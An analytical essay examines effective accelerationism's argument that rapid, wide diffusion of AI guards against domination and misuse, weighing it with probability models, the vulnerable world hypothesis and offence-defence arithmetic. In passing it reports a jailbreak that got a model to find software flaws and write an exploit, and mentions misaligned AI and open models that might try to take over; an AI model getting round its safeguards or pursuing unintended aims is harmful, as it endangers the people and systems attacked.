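# Effective accelerationism's claim that spreading AI quickly protects society against bad actors

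## Who made the claim, and what it says

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began on Twitter, now X, in 2022. Its members think that technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence, should go as fast as possible. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Accelerationists call people with that fear "doomers" and people who want to slow AI down "decels".

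Accelerationists mostly promise abundance (more energy, more growth, longer lives), but they also make an argument about safety. The founders of e/acc argue that if AI spreads quickly to many people, firms and countries, nobody can use it to dominate everyone else, and anyone who is attacked has AI to defend themselves with. By contrast, people who worry about a dangerous tool usually want fewer people to have it. A "bad actor" here is any person, group, company or state that uses AI to harm or dominate others. The definition includes companies and states because the founders worry about them at least as much as about criminals.

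### The founders

Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google, posted as Beff Jezos. His co-founder still uses the pseudonym Bayeslord. They met in late-night Twitter Spaces (live audio conversations) attended by perhaps five to twenty people, and in May 2022 they and two other pseudonymous users published a first newsletter. Verdon announced the movement on Twitter the same month and later admitted the post was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The early texts were nonetheless grand in tone. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes a manifesto in which the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". Well-known investors, including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, soon added "e/acc" to their profiles.

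Verdon posted anonymously until December 2023, when Forbes identified him, partly by comparing recordings of his voice. Fortune (2023) reported that few people had known before then that the man behind the account ran an AI hardware startup, Extropic.

That company gives him a commercial interest in the claim. Extropic is developing a new kind of chip for running AI models, with about $14 million of seed funding as of late 2024, and Verdon hopes for ten thousand times more intelligence per watt. Cheaper, denser computing would let more people run powerful AI on their own machines, which he says a safe society needs. If the public comes to agree with him, Extropic has a bigger market. He has been fairly open about this. While promoting physics-based computing in 2026, he said he was "obviously" biased. His confidence in the argument is therefore weak evidence for it, though his commercial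 interest doesn't make it wrong.

### The premises of 2022

The founders' fullest early statement is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon, as Beff, wrote with Bayeslord in July 2022, around the time he was founding Extropic. Drawing on the physicist Jeremy England, the founders hold that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy (roughly, energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy. They see life, intelligence and economic growth as expressions of this one physical tendency. They also consider capitalism a form of intelligence, because competition moves resources towards whatever proves useful. They argue that central planners can't match it because they see only part of a chaotic system, their information decays on its way up the hierarchy, and their models are too simple. They conclude that variety in companies, technologies and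 cultures keeps a civilisation adaptable, and that regulation tends to suppress that variety.

For that last premise Verdon and Bayeslord lean on a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness within it. The simplest case shows why. Suppose each variety $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the population and grows at a fixed rate $w_i$, and call the average growth rate $\bar{w}$. A variety that grows faster than average gains share at the rate $p_i(w_i-\bar{w})$, and a line of algebra then gives

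$$\frac{d\bar{w}}{dt}=\sum_i p_i\,(w_i-\bar{w})^2,$$

which is just the variance. If every variety grows at the same rate, the sum is zero and the average never improves.

This result describes how fast a population adapts. It has no term for harm, and "fitness" in it means only growth. Verdon more or less conceded the point in 2023, when he said that more variance brings more potential for both downside and upside. So even a reader who accepts all the premises of the *Notes* doesn't yet have a reason to think that spreading AI protects anybody.

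The founders also don't discuss misuse there. Their closest remark is about fault tolerance, a system's ability to keep working when some of its parts fail or are corrupted. They write that top-down control lacks fault tolerance because corruption at the "root nodes" of a hierarchy, the few people at the top, undermines everything below.

### How misuse entered the argument

Bayeslord, one of the movement's founders, made the claim about bad actors on 3 March 2023, in a Twitter Space with Verdon, Andreessen and others. A rough typed transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, survives on diyhpl.us, but its wording may not be exact. That day someone had put the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA on a file-sharing network. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download,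 usually because the developer chose to publish them. Andreessen asked what would come of the leak over the next twelve months.

Bayeslord answered by describing a situation in which a few companies keep powerful systems behind APIs, interfaces that let customers send requests without holding the model, while ordinary people and the infrastructure they depend on have very little. In that situation, Bayeslord argued, building a powerful system "for nefarious purposes" offers a lot of "alpha", a trader's word for returns above the market's. If the models spread, everyone adapts and the advantage shrinks. Bayeslord thought no central body could upgrade all of civilisation's infrastructure against each new capability, so the capabilities have to reach every part of it. Bayeslord called this process "alpha dissipation".

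In the same conversation, Verdon gave other reasons for openness. He said open-source software is robust against authoritarian control because people can keep altering a model faster than an authority can devise controls for it. He also said millions of users would find better designs than a couple of hundred researchers in San Francisco, and he spoke of a responsibility to spread the ownership of computing power. The point about misuse in the diyhpl.us transcript comes from his co-founder.

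That evening, Bayeslord also explained a political motive, which came from a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future technology might make civilisation very easy to destroy. In Bayeslord's loose paraphrase, Bostrom's remedy was worldwide surveillance with predictive policing and a world government. Bayeslord did not want to live in a panopticon, and feared that people with money and influence over AI policy were moving towards one. Alpha dissipation, by contrast, offers a way to cope with dangerous capabilities without mass surveillance.

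The following week, the two founders defended e/acc again in the Moment of Zen episode *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), against the AI entrepreneur Nathan Labenz and others. One chapter is titled "Upgrading civilizational infrastructure", which was Bayeslord's theme in the Space.

On Twitter they mostly posted slogans. Verdon later said this was because hardly anyone reads a long, careful post, while a hundred short ones a day get plenty of views. He also said he had deliberately taken the position opposite to the prevailing one to create a second pole of opinion, which is a reason not to read the early posts too literally. In a Twitter post that The New Atlantis quotes, Bayeslord objected to the idea that e/acc opposes work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) and called "reliability engineering" valuable. Bayeslord also wished defeat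 on "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry" in the same post.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from an interview published in December 2023, Verdon described his priority as "a near equilibrium of capabilities", with open-source AI not too far behind the leading companies. He feared that a cartel of big AI firms and government would monopolize the technology. He also argued that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so customers will avoid unreliable AI and the market will select for systems that are safe and do what their users want. A year later he made his case to the libertarian magazine Reason, in an episode titled *Guillaume Verdon* and subtitled "Should We Have a 'Second Amendment for AI'?", a reference to the American constitutional right to bear arms. The episode's summary describes Extropic's work as making sure that human-level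 AI arrives quickly and stays beyond the control of any single corporation or government.

Verdon gave the fullest version of the claim in July 2026, in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu and two documentary makers. He called a huge gap in AI power "the greatest danger", because a party with far better AI could model its rivals well enough to control them. His remedy was "AI diffusion", which meant spreading the capabilities as widely as possible, with open source as a useful though imperfect means. One of the film-makers later asked whether he would want China to pause its most advanced AI work if the United States did. Verdon replied that neither country would really stop, and he rejected the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. He then acknowledged that people can use AI to cause chaos, but said the antidote is better AI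 that strengthens the systems under attack, whether computer networks or biological ones. The interviewer summarised this as "A good guy with a good AI", and Verdon agreed.

He had also softened his position by then. He told Manifold that he used to want pure decentralisation but now thought some balance with central authority was important. He also said that some regulation of AI might eventually make sense, though he still preferred none for now.

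### The claim in four steps

Put together, these statements make an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. The worst bad actor is whoever holds far stronger AI than everyone else.
2. Diffusion narrows that gap.
3. Defenders with better AI can answer misuse.
4. Markets favour AI that does what people want.

Verdon and Bayeslord made these points over more than three years, in answer to different questions, so the order of the steps and the links between them are a reconstruction. Their own words support the individual steps better, though some more than others.

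Verdon explicitly stated the substance of step 1 in 2026. "Worst bad actor" is a paraphrase, since he spoke of a dangerous gap and did not rank bad actors. He pictures a company or state that is already at the top, whereas Bayeslord's slightly different version from 2023 has someone building a powerful system because nearly everyone else is defenceless against it. In both versions, the danger lies in the capability gap, the difference between the AI available to the strongest holder and the AI available to everyone else.

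Both founders state step 2 explicitly, but the claim is limited. Verdon told Manifold that not everyone needs a supercomputer in the basement, as long as the gap gets smaller.

Step 3 is also explicit but little developed, consisting of a few sentences from Verdon in 2026 and Bayeslord's earlier remark that society would adapt. It also fits poorly with step 2, because if diffusion works, attackers and defenders have much the same AI. The defenders' AI is then "better" only if they have some further advantage, such as greater numbers, more money or earlier access. Verdon called the contest a game of cat and mouse but did not elaborate.

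Step 4 comes from Verdon's answer to a question about reckless development on the Lex Fridman Podcast. It deals with a separate danger, misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It belongs in the argument because giving everyone powerful AI would protect nobody if the AI itself were the threat.

### Two meanings of "faster"

The argument is supposed to favour speed, which could mean faster improvement of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) or faster spread of existing AI. The slogan "accelerate or die" covers both, but the first two steps of the argument support only the faster spread of existing AI.

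The gap in capability between frontier AI and what the public has is roughly the speed of frontier progress multiplied by the delay before the public gets the same capability. Faster progress therefore widens the gap unless diffusion speeds up at least in proportion. Suppose the delay is six months and frontier capability rises by ten points a year (a simplification, since capability has no agreed unit). The gap is then five points. If frontier progress doubles in speed and the delay stays the same, the gap grows to ten points. The delay would have to fall to three months to bring the gap back to five.

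In the Twitter Space in March 2023, Bayeslord said that if making models bigger soon stopped bringing gains, there would be plenty of spare computing power and much wider use of AI. If the gains continued, control over AI would become more centralised over the next couple of years. Verdon expected the former, because he thought a shortage of training data would push AI out of the big data centres and towards its users. That December, Fridman made a similar point to Verdon, saying that both acceleration and deceleration can centralise or decentralise power.

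Later writers have described both trends. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, expected smaller, decentralised, open-source models that are easier to modify and easier to train without detection, and thought they would bring both benefits and risks that existing rules could hardly contain. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that as of July 2026 the best models, the largest computing clusters and many of the best researchers are gathering inside a few closed labs, and that universities have essentially no access to state-of-the-art systems. The two accounts are compatible, because small models can spread everywhere while the most advanced models get further ahead of them.

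In 2026, Verdon urged people who want a good future to contribute to open source and to join the labs that compete with the leader. Open source makes AI available to the public. Another lab at the frontier narrows the gap between the leader and its rivals, but may not help anyone outside those labs.

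## How wide access is meant to stop anyone from dominating

Verdon doesn't think the people who run the big AI labs are villains. He told Manifold that he considers Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a good person, but he worries about who might take the company from him. He calls concentrated AI power a "magnet for power-seeking parasites", who get past people's defences by appealing to their decency, as a biological parasite gets past an immune system. In the scenario he fears, someone founds a lab for the sake of safety and builds the world's most powerful AI, and then a less scrupulous person pushes them aside and takes it.

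A top-down hierarchy is easy to take over, because whoever corrupts the few people at the top controls everything below them. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon gave the example of OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, a few weeks earlier. He said a couple of board members had enough power to bring down the organisation. The example is imperfect, because even in a company with a clear top, staff and investors had enough power to pressure the company into reinstating Altman within days.

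If the captured organisation also has far better AI than anyone else, Verdon thinks it can rule everyone else. Its AI would model how the public thinks and could "engineer consent for anything", so democracy would survive only in name. This is the weakest part of the argument, and the best objection is that the limits Verdon himself sees on well-meaning planners ought to apply to tyrants too. He told Fridman that society is chaotic, so small uncertainties grow exponentially and nobody can forecast it in detail. He also said that even an AI chief executive would struggle to absorb enough information to run a company in which ten thousand people all reported to it.

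The argument still works if it assumes only that a tyrant can stay in power, not that he can forecast society or run it well. Many dictators have wrecked their economies and stayed in power because they could find and crush their opponents. AI that is very good at surveillance, persuasion or hacking could help a dictator do that, even if it fell far short of a complete model of society.

Verdon adds that concentration makes war more likely. If every country merges its government with its labs and builds one hyper-powerful AI, he expects those AIs to compete, perhaps violently. He thinks many smaller systems would have no reason to clash on that scale, but he doesn't explain why, and powers of roughly equal strength have fought some of the largest wars in history.

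### What Verdon would do about it

He wants open source to stay close behind the leading companies, so that "every hacker out there, every grad student" can use AI and help improve it. He also wants more labs at the frontier. He is glad that Elon Musk is trying to catch up, and wants Musk to have competitors too. In the longer run, he wants everyone to own a personal AI that runs on their own computer and keeps learning from them. He argues that the committee controlling a centralised AI can quietly slant what the AI tells people.

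Wide access can't stop anyone from dominating if someone controls the chips. Verdon told Fridman that Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing, and ASML makes the lithography machines. He said that anyone who attacks or co-opts one of the three more or less controls the field. Extropic's hardware is supposed to offer a way around these companies.

His legal proposal is a "Second Amendment" for AI computing power, which he was already discussing with Reason in 2024. He would also extend the First Amendment's protection of free speech to "synthetic speech". He fears that a government could ban GPUs (the chips that run most AI) for everyone but itself and a few favoured firms, then use its advantage to gain more power. A constitutional right would block that ban. But a household has less computing power than a frontier lab mainly because it has less money,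 and a right to own chips wouldn't change that.

Verdon asks only for a "quasi equilibrium" of capabilities, and by 2026 he also accepted a limited role for central rules. He reasoned that central authorities receive little information about a complex society, so they should exert little control over it. His example was the US central bank, which he said makes one choice at the national scale and leaves the rest to companies. He didn't say what the equivalent single choice would be for AI.

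### Five holders

Verdon takes his model of a safe society from quantum computing, his old field. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so fragile that stray heat or radiation corrupts them. Engineers therefore spread each piece of information over many qubits, so they can recover it even if a few are corrupted. Verdon thinks society should spread power widely for the same reason. People "can get corrupted, they can get bought out", he told Fridman, and he thinks a society that spreads power widely can withstand losing a few of them.

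A much simpler case shows when this helps. The numbers here are only an illustration and don't estimate any real risk. Suppose five holders have equally powerful AI, and each goes bad with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If a bad outcome requires a majority of them, its probability is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5\approx 0.009,$$

or 0.9%. With a single holder it would have been 10%, so spreading the power has cut the risk more than tenfold. Now suppose that any one bad holder can do the damage alone. The probability becomes

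$$1-(0.9)^5\approx 0.41,$$

or 41%, and spreading the power has made things about four times worse.

Seizing control of a society is mostly like the first case, because a would-be ruler needs the others to cooperate or to be too weak to resist, and holders who stay honest can stop the attempt. Releasing a pathogen is like the second. Someone who can make a contagious virus can release it without anyone's agreement, and the other four can't undo the release by behaving well.

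As the number of holders grows, a bad majority becomes less likely, but at least one bad holder becomes more likely. With a hundred holders, the former is practically impossible and the latter practically certain. With a million, the chance of at least one bad holder is 63% even if each has only a one-in-a-million chance of going bad.

The example also gives "rough equality" a definite meaning, which Verdon doesn't. The risk stays at 0.9% as long as any two of the five holders together are weaker than the other three, even if the five aren't identical. If one holder is stronger than the other four combined, the risk depends only on that holder and goes back to 10%.

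Independence among the labs matters just as much. If there is also a 5% chance that a single event corrupts all five labs at once, the chance of a bad majority rises from 0.9% to about 5.8%. Labs that buy from the same chip supplier or answer to the same government are exposed to such an event, so counting labs exaggerates how safe the arrangement is.

Later in the podcast, Verdon explained that error correction works only if the individual qubits are good enough, a condition he doesn't carry over to politics. Below a certain quality, a bigger system adds more errors than it removes. In the majority case, the corresponding threshold is one half. More holders help as long as each is more likely than not to stay honest, which seems a safe assumption. The pathogen case has no threshold, because each additional holder adds some risk, however reliable the holders are.

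### Bostrom's black ball

Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Bayeslord brought up in the Twitter Space of March 2023, is largely about threats of the second kind. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed blessings). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His best-known example is "easy nukes", a world where physics lets anyone set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and an electric current. Most people would never do it, but among billions a few would, and those few would be enough to destroy civilisation.

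Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", meaning weak preventive policing, weak global governance and people with very varied motives. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that he has shown it to be true. The arithmetic of the five holders shows why he takes it seriously. To keep the risk at 10% with a million holders, each could have at most about a one-in-ten-million chance of going bad.

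Verdon rejects the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons because, he says, nuclear weapons only destroy while intelligence creates order. That doesn't really answer Bostrom's point, since the black ball could be something that AI helps a person make. Verdon gave an example himself when he told Manifold that people obsessed with bioweapons start exploring designs close to the worst outcomes, and then perhaps a virus leaks from the lab. He concludes that people should stop dwelling on such things. But in his example a single careless lab harms everyone, so once everyone has the means to make such a virus, his advice works only if everyone follows it.

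Bayeslord replied that Bostrom's remedy, worldwide surveillance and a world government, is worse. According to the diyhpl.us transcript, Bayeslord had taken the paper seriously when it came out, and found such a government more plausible after Covid. Bayeslord also thought it was hubris to believe that anyone can write rules to steer something as complex as civilisation. Such rules might work for a day or a week, but Bayeslord called the idea that they could work over thousands of years "laughable". In the 2026 interview, Stephen Hsu made the political part of the objection more sharply, arguing that if the controls leave out Singapore, Singapore keeps building AI and wins, so the controls have to cover the whole planet, and whoever runs them can control everyone.

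This is a good argument against the remedy, a world surveillance authority, which would concentrate more power than any institution ever built. It would be like the lone holder with a 10% chance of going bad in the five-holder example, except that nobody outside would be left to stop it and its rule might never end. Bostrom himself acknowledges that danger.

The reply doesn't address the hypothesis. If there is a black ball in the urn, wide access leads to disaster however much people would hate living in a panopticon. Bayeslord also treats spreading everything and watching everyone as the only options, but a society could try to hold back the few capabilities that let one person kill millions and spread the rest. An accelerationist can answer that this would fail because people will rebuild whatever the authorities withhold. That may well be right, but it means the danger is hard to avoid,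 which is Bostrom's worry.

Hsu's premise is also too strong for now. Training a frontier model takes an enormous computing cluster, and few exist, so inspectors could monitor the big data centres without monitoring every basement. Better chips would gradually make this milder option unworkable. If Extropic reaches its target of ten thousand times more intelligence per watt, it will help create conditions in which only a panopticon could enforce a ban.

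### Is the gap closing?

In December 2026, the best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the best public models. That looks fairly good by Verdon's standard that open source should be "not too far behind".

The leading labs have unreleased models that are stronger than the best public ones, and they give some customers access before others. Earlier in the year, Anthropic gave a model called Mythos to an exclusive group of users. It later released Fable, a version with the same underlying capabilities and more safeguards, to the general public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Someone with an open-weight model is therefore behind the public, the public is behind the selected customers, and those customers are behind the lab's own staff. Comparisons of public models leave out this last gap, which also affects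 who could dominate whom.

A delay of a few months also matters more when frontier AI improves faster, even if progress is "just one big exponential", as Verdon told Fridman he expects. If capability doubles every $d$ months and everyone else is $\tau$ months behind, the leader is $2^{\tau/d}$ times as capable as the rest. With an illustrative delay of six months, the leader is twice as capable if capability doubles every six months, and four times as capable if it doubles every three.

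AI could speed up AI development by helping with research, and open-weight developers can use it for that too. If they speed up as much as the leading labs do, and their delay shrinks in proportion, the gap in capability stays the same. But the lab with the best AI can use it for its own research without sharing it.

Verdon's two aims therefore conflict. Someone who cared only about the capability gap would want the leading lab to share its work sooner or to slow down until the others caught up, and slowing down is at odds with accelerationism.

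### The Fable and Mythos dispute

Verdon thinks what happened to Anthropic in June 2026 has already shown that concentration backfires. He told Manifold that the company had lost control of its model, which had gone to "warfare" against Anthropic's wishes and was no longer available to its other customers. If OpenAI and Musk's company xAI had also had models in the same class as Mythos, he said, "we wouldn't be having this conversation".

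On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic gave the time of the order as 5:21pm and complained that the letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. The company shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of US export controls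 against a particular frontier model.

The cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 find several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Late in June the government let more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. A single safety filter fixed the problem by blocking the Amazon technique, Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic also agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release.

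Verdon conflates two disputes. In March, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The June order limited who could use Fable and Mythos but didn't give them to the military.

Fear of too many people having access, rather than concentration, prompted the June order. Officials feared that hostile actors would jailbreak the models, and they acted within days of Fable's general release. The government issued the order even though other public models could already find the flaws in question, which counts against Verdon's suggestion that rival labs with equally strong models might have made it look pointless. The government could also have sent the same letter to OpenAI and xAI, which are American companies too, so the three labs are not independent in the sense used in the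 five-holder example.

The episode is also evidence against the idea that whoever leads in AI capability will dominate, at least with a lead of today's size. The company with some of the world's strongest AI switched it off within hours because the Commerce Department told it to.

Verdon has a stronger case when he argues for owning AI rather than depending on a company that rents it out. One letter to one company cut off customers worldwide, including Americans whom the order didn't cover. People running a downloaded model would have kept working through those eighteen days, and nobody could have made them install the filter. The settlement also drew the lab and the state closer together, which Verdon has warned against since 2023, though he told Manifold he thinks the AI policy of the administration responsible has been good.

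## Whether defenders gain more than attackers

If one person can do great damage alone, giving everyone else roughly equal AI helps little. In the July 2026 interview with Manifold, Verdon responds to this problem by proposing to use better AI to strengthen whatever that person might attack. He doesn't expect either side to win permanently, so his claim has to be that defenders stay far enough ahead while both sides keep improving.

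The film-maker who summed this up as "A good guy with a good AI" was echoing a slogan of American gun-rights advocates, which Wroe (2026) also mentions in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*. The comparison with guns makes Verdon's idea seem weaker than it is. An armed defender has to spot the attacker in time because a gun can't block a bullet, but a software fix works against attackers nobody has identified, and one person can write it for everyone who runs the program.

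In the same interview, however, Verdon blamed Anthropic's trouble with the government on the company's decision to train a model specifically for cyber "weaponization", and thought it should have aimed for a model that was just very intelligent. This position makes his own remedy harder to build, because an AI that strengthens a network has to find the network's weak points first, and an attacker could use the same information.

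### AI and nuclear weapons

Verdon objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons only destroy. The objection has some merit, since a model that can write an attack on a program can often write the fix too.

Nuclear physics also makes power stations possible, however, and governments have shared reactors fairly widely while guarding enriched uranium and plutonium. Guarding AI's most dangerous capabilities in the same way would be harder, since enriching uranium takes a large plant and copying a model's weights costs almost nothing.

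The balance of capabilities that Verdon wants is rather like nuclear strategy. Between nuclear powers, such a balance has depended on deterrence, since nobody has a reliable defence against a large missile attack. Deterrence only works against an attacker whom the victim can identify and who has something to lose. Governments usually meet both conditions, but an anonymous hacker or someone who secretly releases a virus doesn't, so protection against them has to come from effective defences.

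### How much better defence has to get

Suppose attackers make $N$ attempts a year and a fraction $s$ of them succeed. Diffusion multiplies the attempts by $k$, because more people can now try, and better defences change the success rate to $s'$. The number of successful attacks falls only if

$$kNs'<Ns,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s'<\frac{s}{k}.$$

If attackers make 100 attempts and 5% succeed, there are five successful attacks. If the spread of AI raises the number of attempts to 400, defenders are better off only if fewer than 1.25% succeed. Cutting the success rate from 5% to 2% would more than halve it, but the number of successful attacks would still rise from five to eight.

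The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter, that defence beats offence in most cases in computer security, but that offence is getting "a lot more shots on goal". Attackers had just compromised two widely used software packages, LiteLLM and Axios.

Severity matters too. If the average successful attack used to do damage $L$ and now does $L'$, total harm falls only if

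$$k\cdot\frac{s'}{s}\cdot\frac{L'}{L}<1.$$

If 1% of the 400 attempts succeed, there are four successful attacks, one fewer than before. But if each does one and a half times as much damage, the total damage equals that of six earlier attacks. Where a single success could kill millions, that one case dominates the average, so a long run of successful defences against small attacks provides little evidence about whether the condition holds.

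Defenders also need time to install a fix. Suppose attackers with a new model succeed 10% of the time until the fixes are in place and 0.5% of the time afterwards, and make their 400 attempts evenly over a year. If installation takes 30 days, the average success rate is

$$\frac{30\times 10\%+335\times 0.5\%}{365}\approx 1.28\%,$$

which gives about 5.1 successful attacks, slightly more than the original five. If it takes 14 days, there are about 3.5. If defenders have the model early enough to install the fixes before attackers get it, there are only two. Real attackers would hurry to strike before the fixes arrived, so the delay matters even more than these figures suggest.

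A head start helps defenders a lot. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones for several years. The essay, which is mainly about open models that might try to take over, argues that if the closed models are aligned, they will have six months to warn people and prepare, and defenders will still have the advantage afterwards. The same reasoning applies to human attackers.

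This conflicts with Verdon's aim, because those six months are part of the capability gap he wants to shrink. He wants the public close behind the labs, but the public includes attackers, whom defenders want as far behind as possible. Giving many defenders early access would ease the conflict, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a defender, and Verdon distrusts that sort of power.

### From a design to a weapon

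Verdon debated the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). They discussed openly published designs for the F-16 fighter jet, and then offence and defence.

An AI model's weights are much closer to a finished product than the blueprint for an F-16 is. Building the aircraft also takes special alloys and a jet engine factory, and using it takes trained pilots and a runway. Few groups have all that, and most of those are governments that can already get fighter jets. Publishing the design might even help defenders, who could study the aircraft's weaknesses. Someone who downloads a model's weights needs only suitable computers to run it, which they can rent, and may need little else to attack software.

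Biology is somewhere in between. A model can explain how to grow a virus, but a person still has to do it at a laboratory bench, where beginners make mistakes that written instructions don't prevent. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory to test how much AI helps novices with this work. Among the 153 participants, help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks.

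That supports Verdon's argument to a limited extent. Only attempts by people with some chance of success matter in the break-even condition, and giving novices a chatbot apparently didn't create many more such attempts.

However, a trial of this size could easily miss an effect as dangerous as a doubling in the number of competent attackers. Split evenly, 153 people make two groups of about 76. If AI had doubled the share of people who succeeded from 10% to 20%, the trial would probably have failed to detect it. The trial also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills and may lack only a plan.

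The models in the trial are also well out of date. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its risk threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). That was a precautionary judgement rather than a laboratory result, but it makes the trial a poor guide to what a novice could do with the best current models.

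The developer of a closed model can at least try to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic, for example, blocks requests for help making sarin gas. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) warns that such safeguards have serious limits, since Anthropic's improved resistance to jailbreaks held only for certain sets of tests. The article argues for a nationwide "digital immune system", much like Verdon's antidote. But the safeguards still stop some people, whereas anyone with a model's weights can retrain it until it no longer refuses. For biology, then, open release removes an obstacle for attackers, and whether defenders gain enough to offset this depends on things other than AI models.

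### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to build defensive technologies first. He calls this position d/acc, for defensive or decentralised acceleration. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argued that people have to choose which technologies to speed up, because the profit motive alone won't lead to the right ones.

A restaurant that installs good air filters protects its customers and everyone those customers would have infected later. The restaurant can't charge those other people, so it buys less filtration than would be best for everyone. An extortionist who breaks into a hospital's computers, by contrast, keeps the ransom. Faster progress makes both filters and break-ins cheaper, but speed alone doesn't ensure that the filters come first.

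Verdon and Buterin debated this in March 2026 in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Both favour decentralisation, and one chapter of almost twenty minutes covers open source, open hardware and local AI. In its summary of the episode, a16z crypto describes d/acc as accelerating more carefully to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. The topics it lists include whether anyone can steer acceleration at all.

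Verdon has given two answers to that. He told Manifold that nobody has the power to stop progress and that "anything that can happen will happen". Later in the interview he said the world is "way more steerable than you think", and that he wanted to steer the "tech tree", the branching paths that technology might take. He left quantum computing to do it. His career is decent evidence for Buterin's premise, because if one physicist with a startup can bring a new kind of chip forward by twenty years, as Verdon suggests he might have done, governments and donors can presumably bring forward better vaccines.

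Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who finds the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Pachocki also thinks that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes. His argument supports faster progress at the frontier, with labs using the results for defence, but it doesn't require them to release the weights. It is also harder to accept from him because his company sells the models.

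Buterin's programme is most convincing for technologies that attackers can hardly use. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, a reply to a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, lists several defences against airborne disease. One is equipment that detects viruses nobody has seen before, which the usual PCR tests can't do because they look for known sequences. Others would strengthen people's immune systems. He estimates that better air could cut transmission by a factor of four, that people who learn at once that they are infected and need to quarantine could cut it by three, and that even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways could cut it by 1.5. Together that makes

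$$4\times 3\times 1.5=18.$$

A disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies out if they infect fewer. A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to between 0.7 and 1, so even measles would barely spread. With only a tenfold reduction, the low end of Buterin's range, it would still spread.

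Multiplying the factors assumes that each defence works as well alongside the others as it does alone, which is optimistic. Someone designing a pathogen might also choose one that spreads by a different route. Still, these defences would also protect people against ordinary flu, so they would be very valuable even if nobody ever made a weapon.

The main objection is that people can strengthen biological systems only slowly. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with a strong presumption in favour of open source and credits it with helping alignment research. But it predicts that offence will heavily outpace defence in the long term, because human bodies are "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface" even if infrastructure keeps up. "Fixed" is a little too strong, since filters and vaccines can reduce the exposure, but they take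 time. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Better AI can shorten the design stage, but that stage was already the shortest.

Strong defence in some fields can partly make up for weak defence in others, though less than some people hope. Good computer security can prevent the theft of dangerous genetic data, or tampering with the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders, but it can't slow the spread of a virus once someone has released it.

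### Software

Verdon's claim is strongest in computer security, because defenders can benefit even if attackers have the same AI. Developers can run the model on new code before releasing it, and so get the first chance to find its flaws. They also have the source code, which attackers often lack, and one fix can protect every copy of the program. This partly answers the objection that diffusion leaves nobody with a "better" AI.

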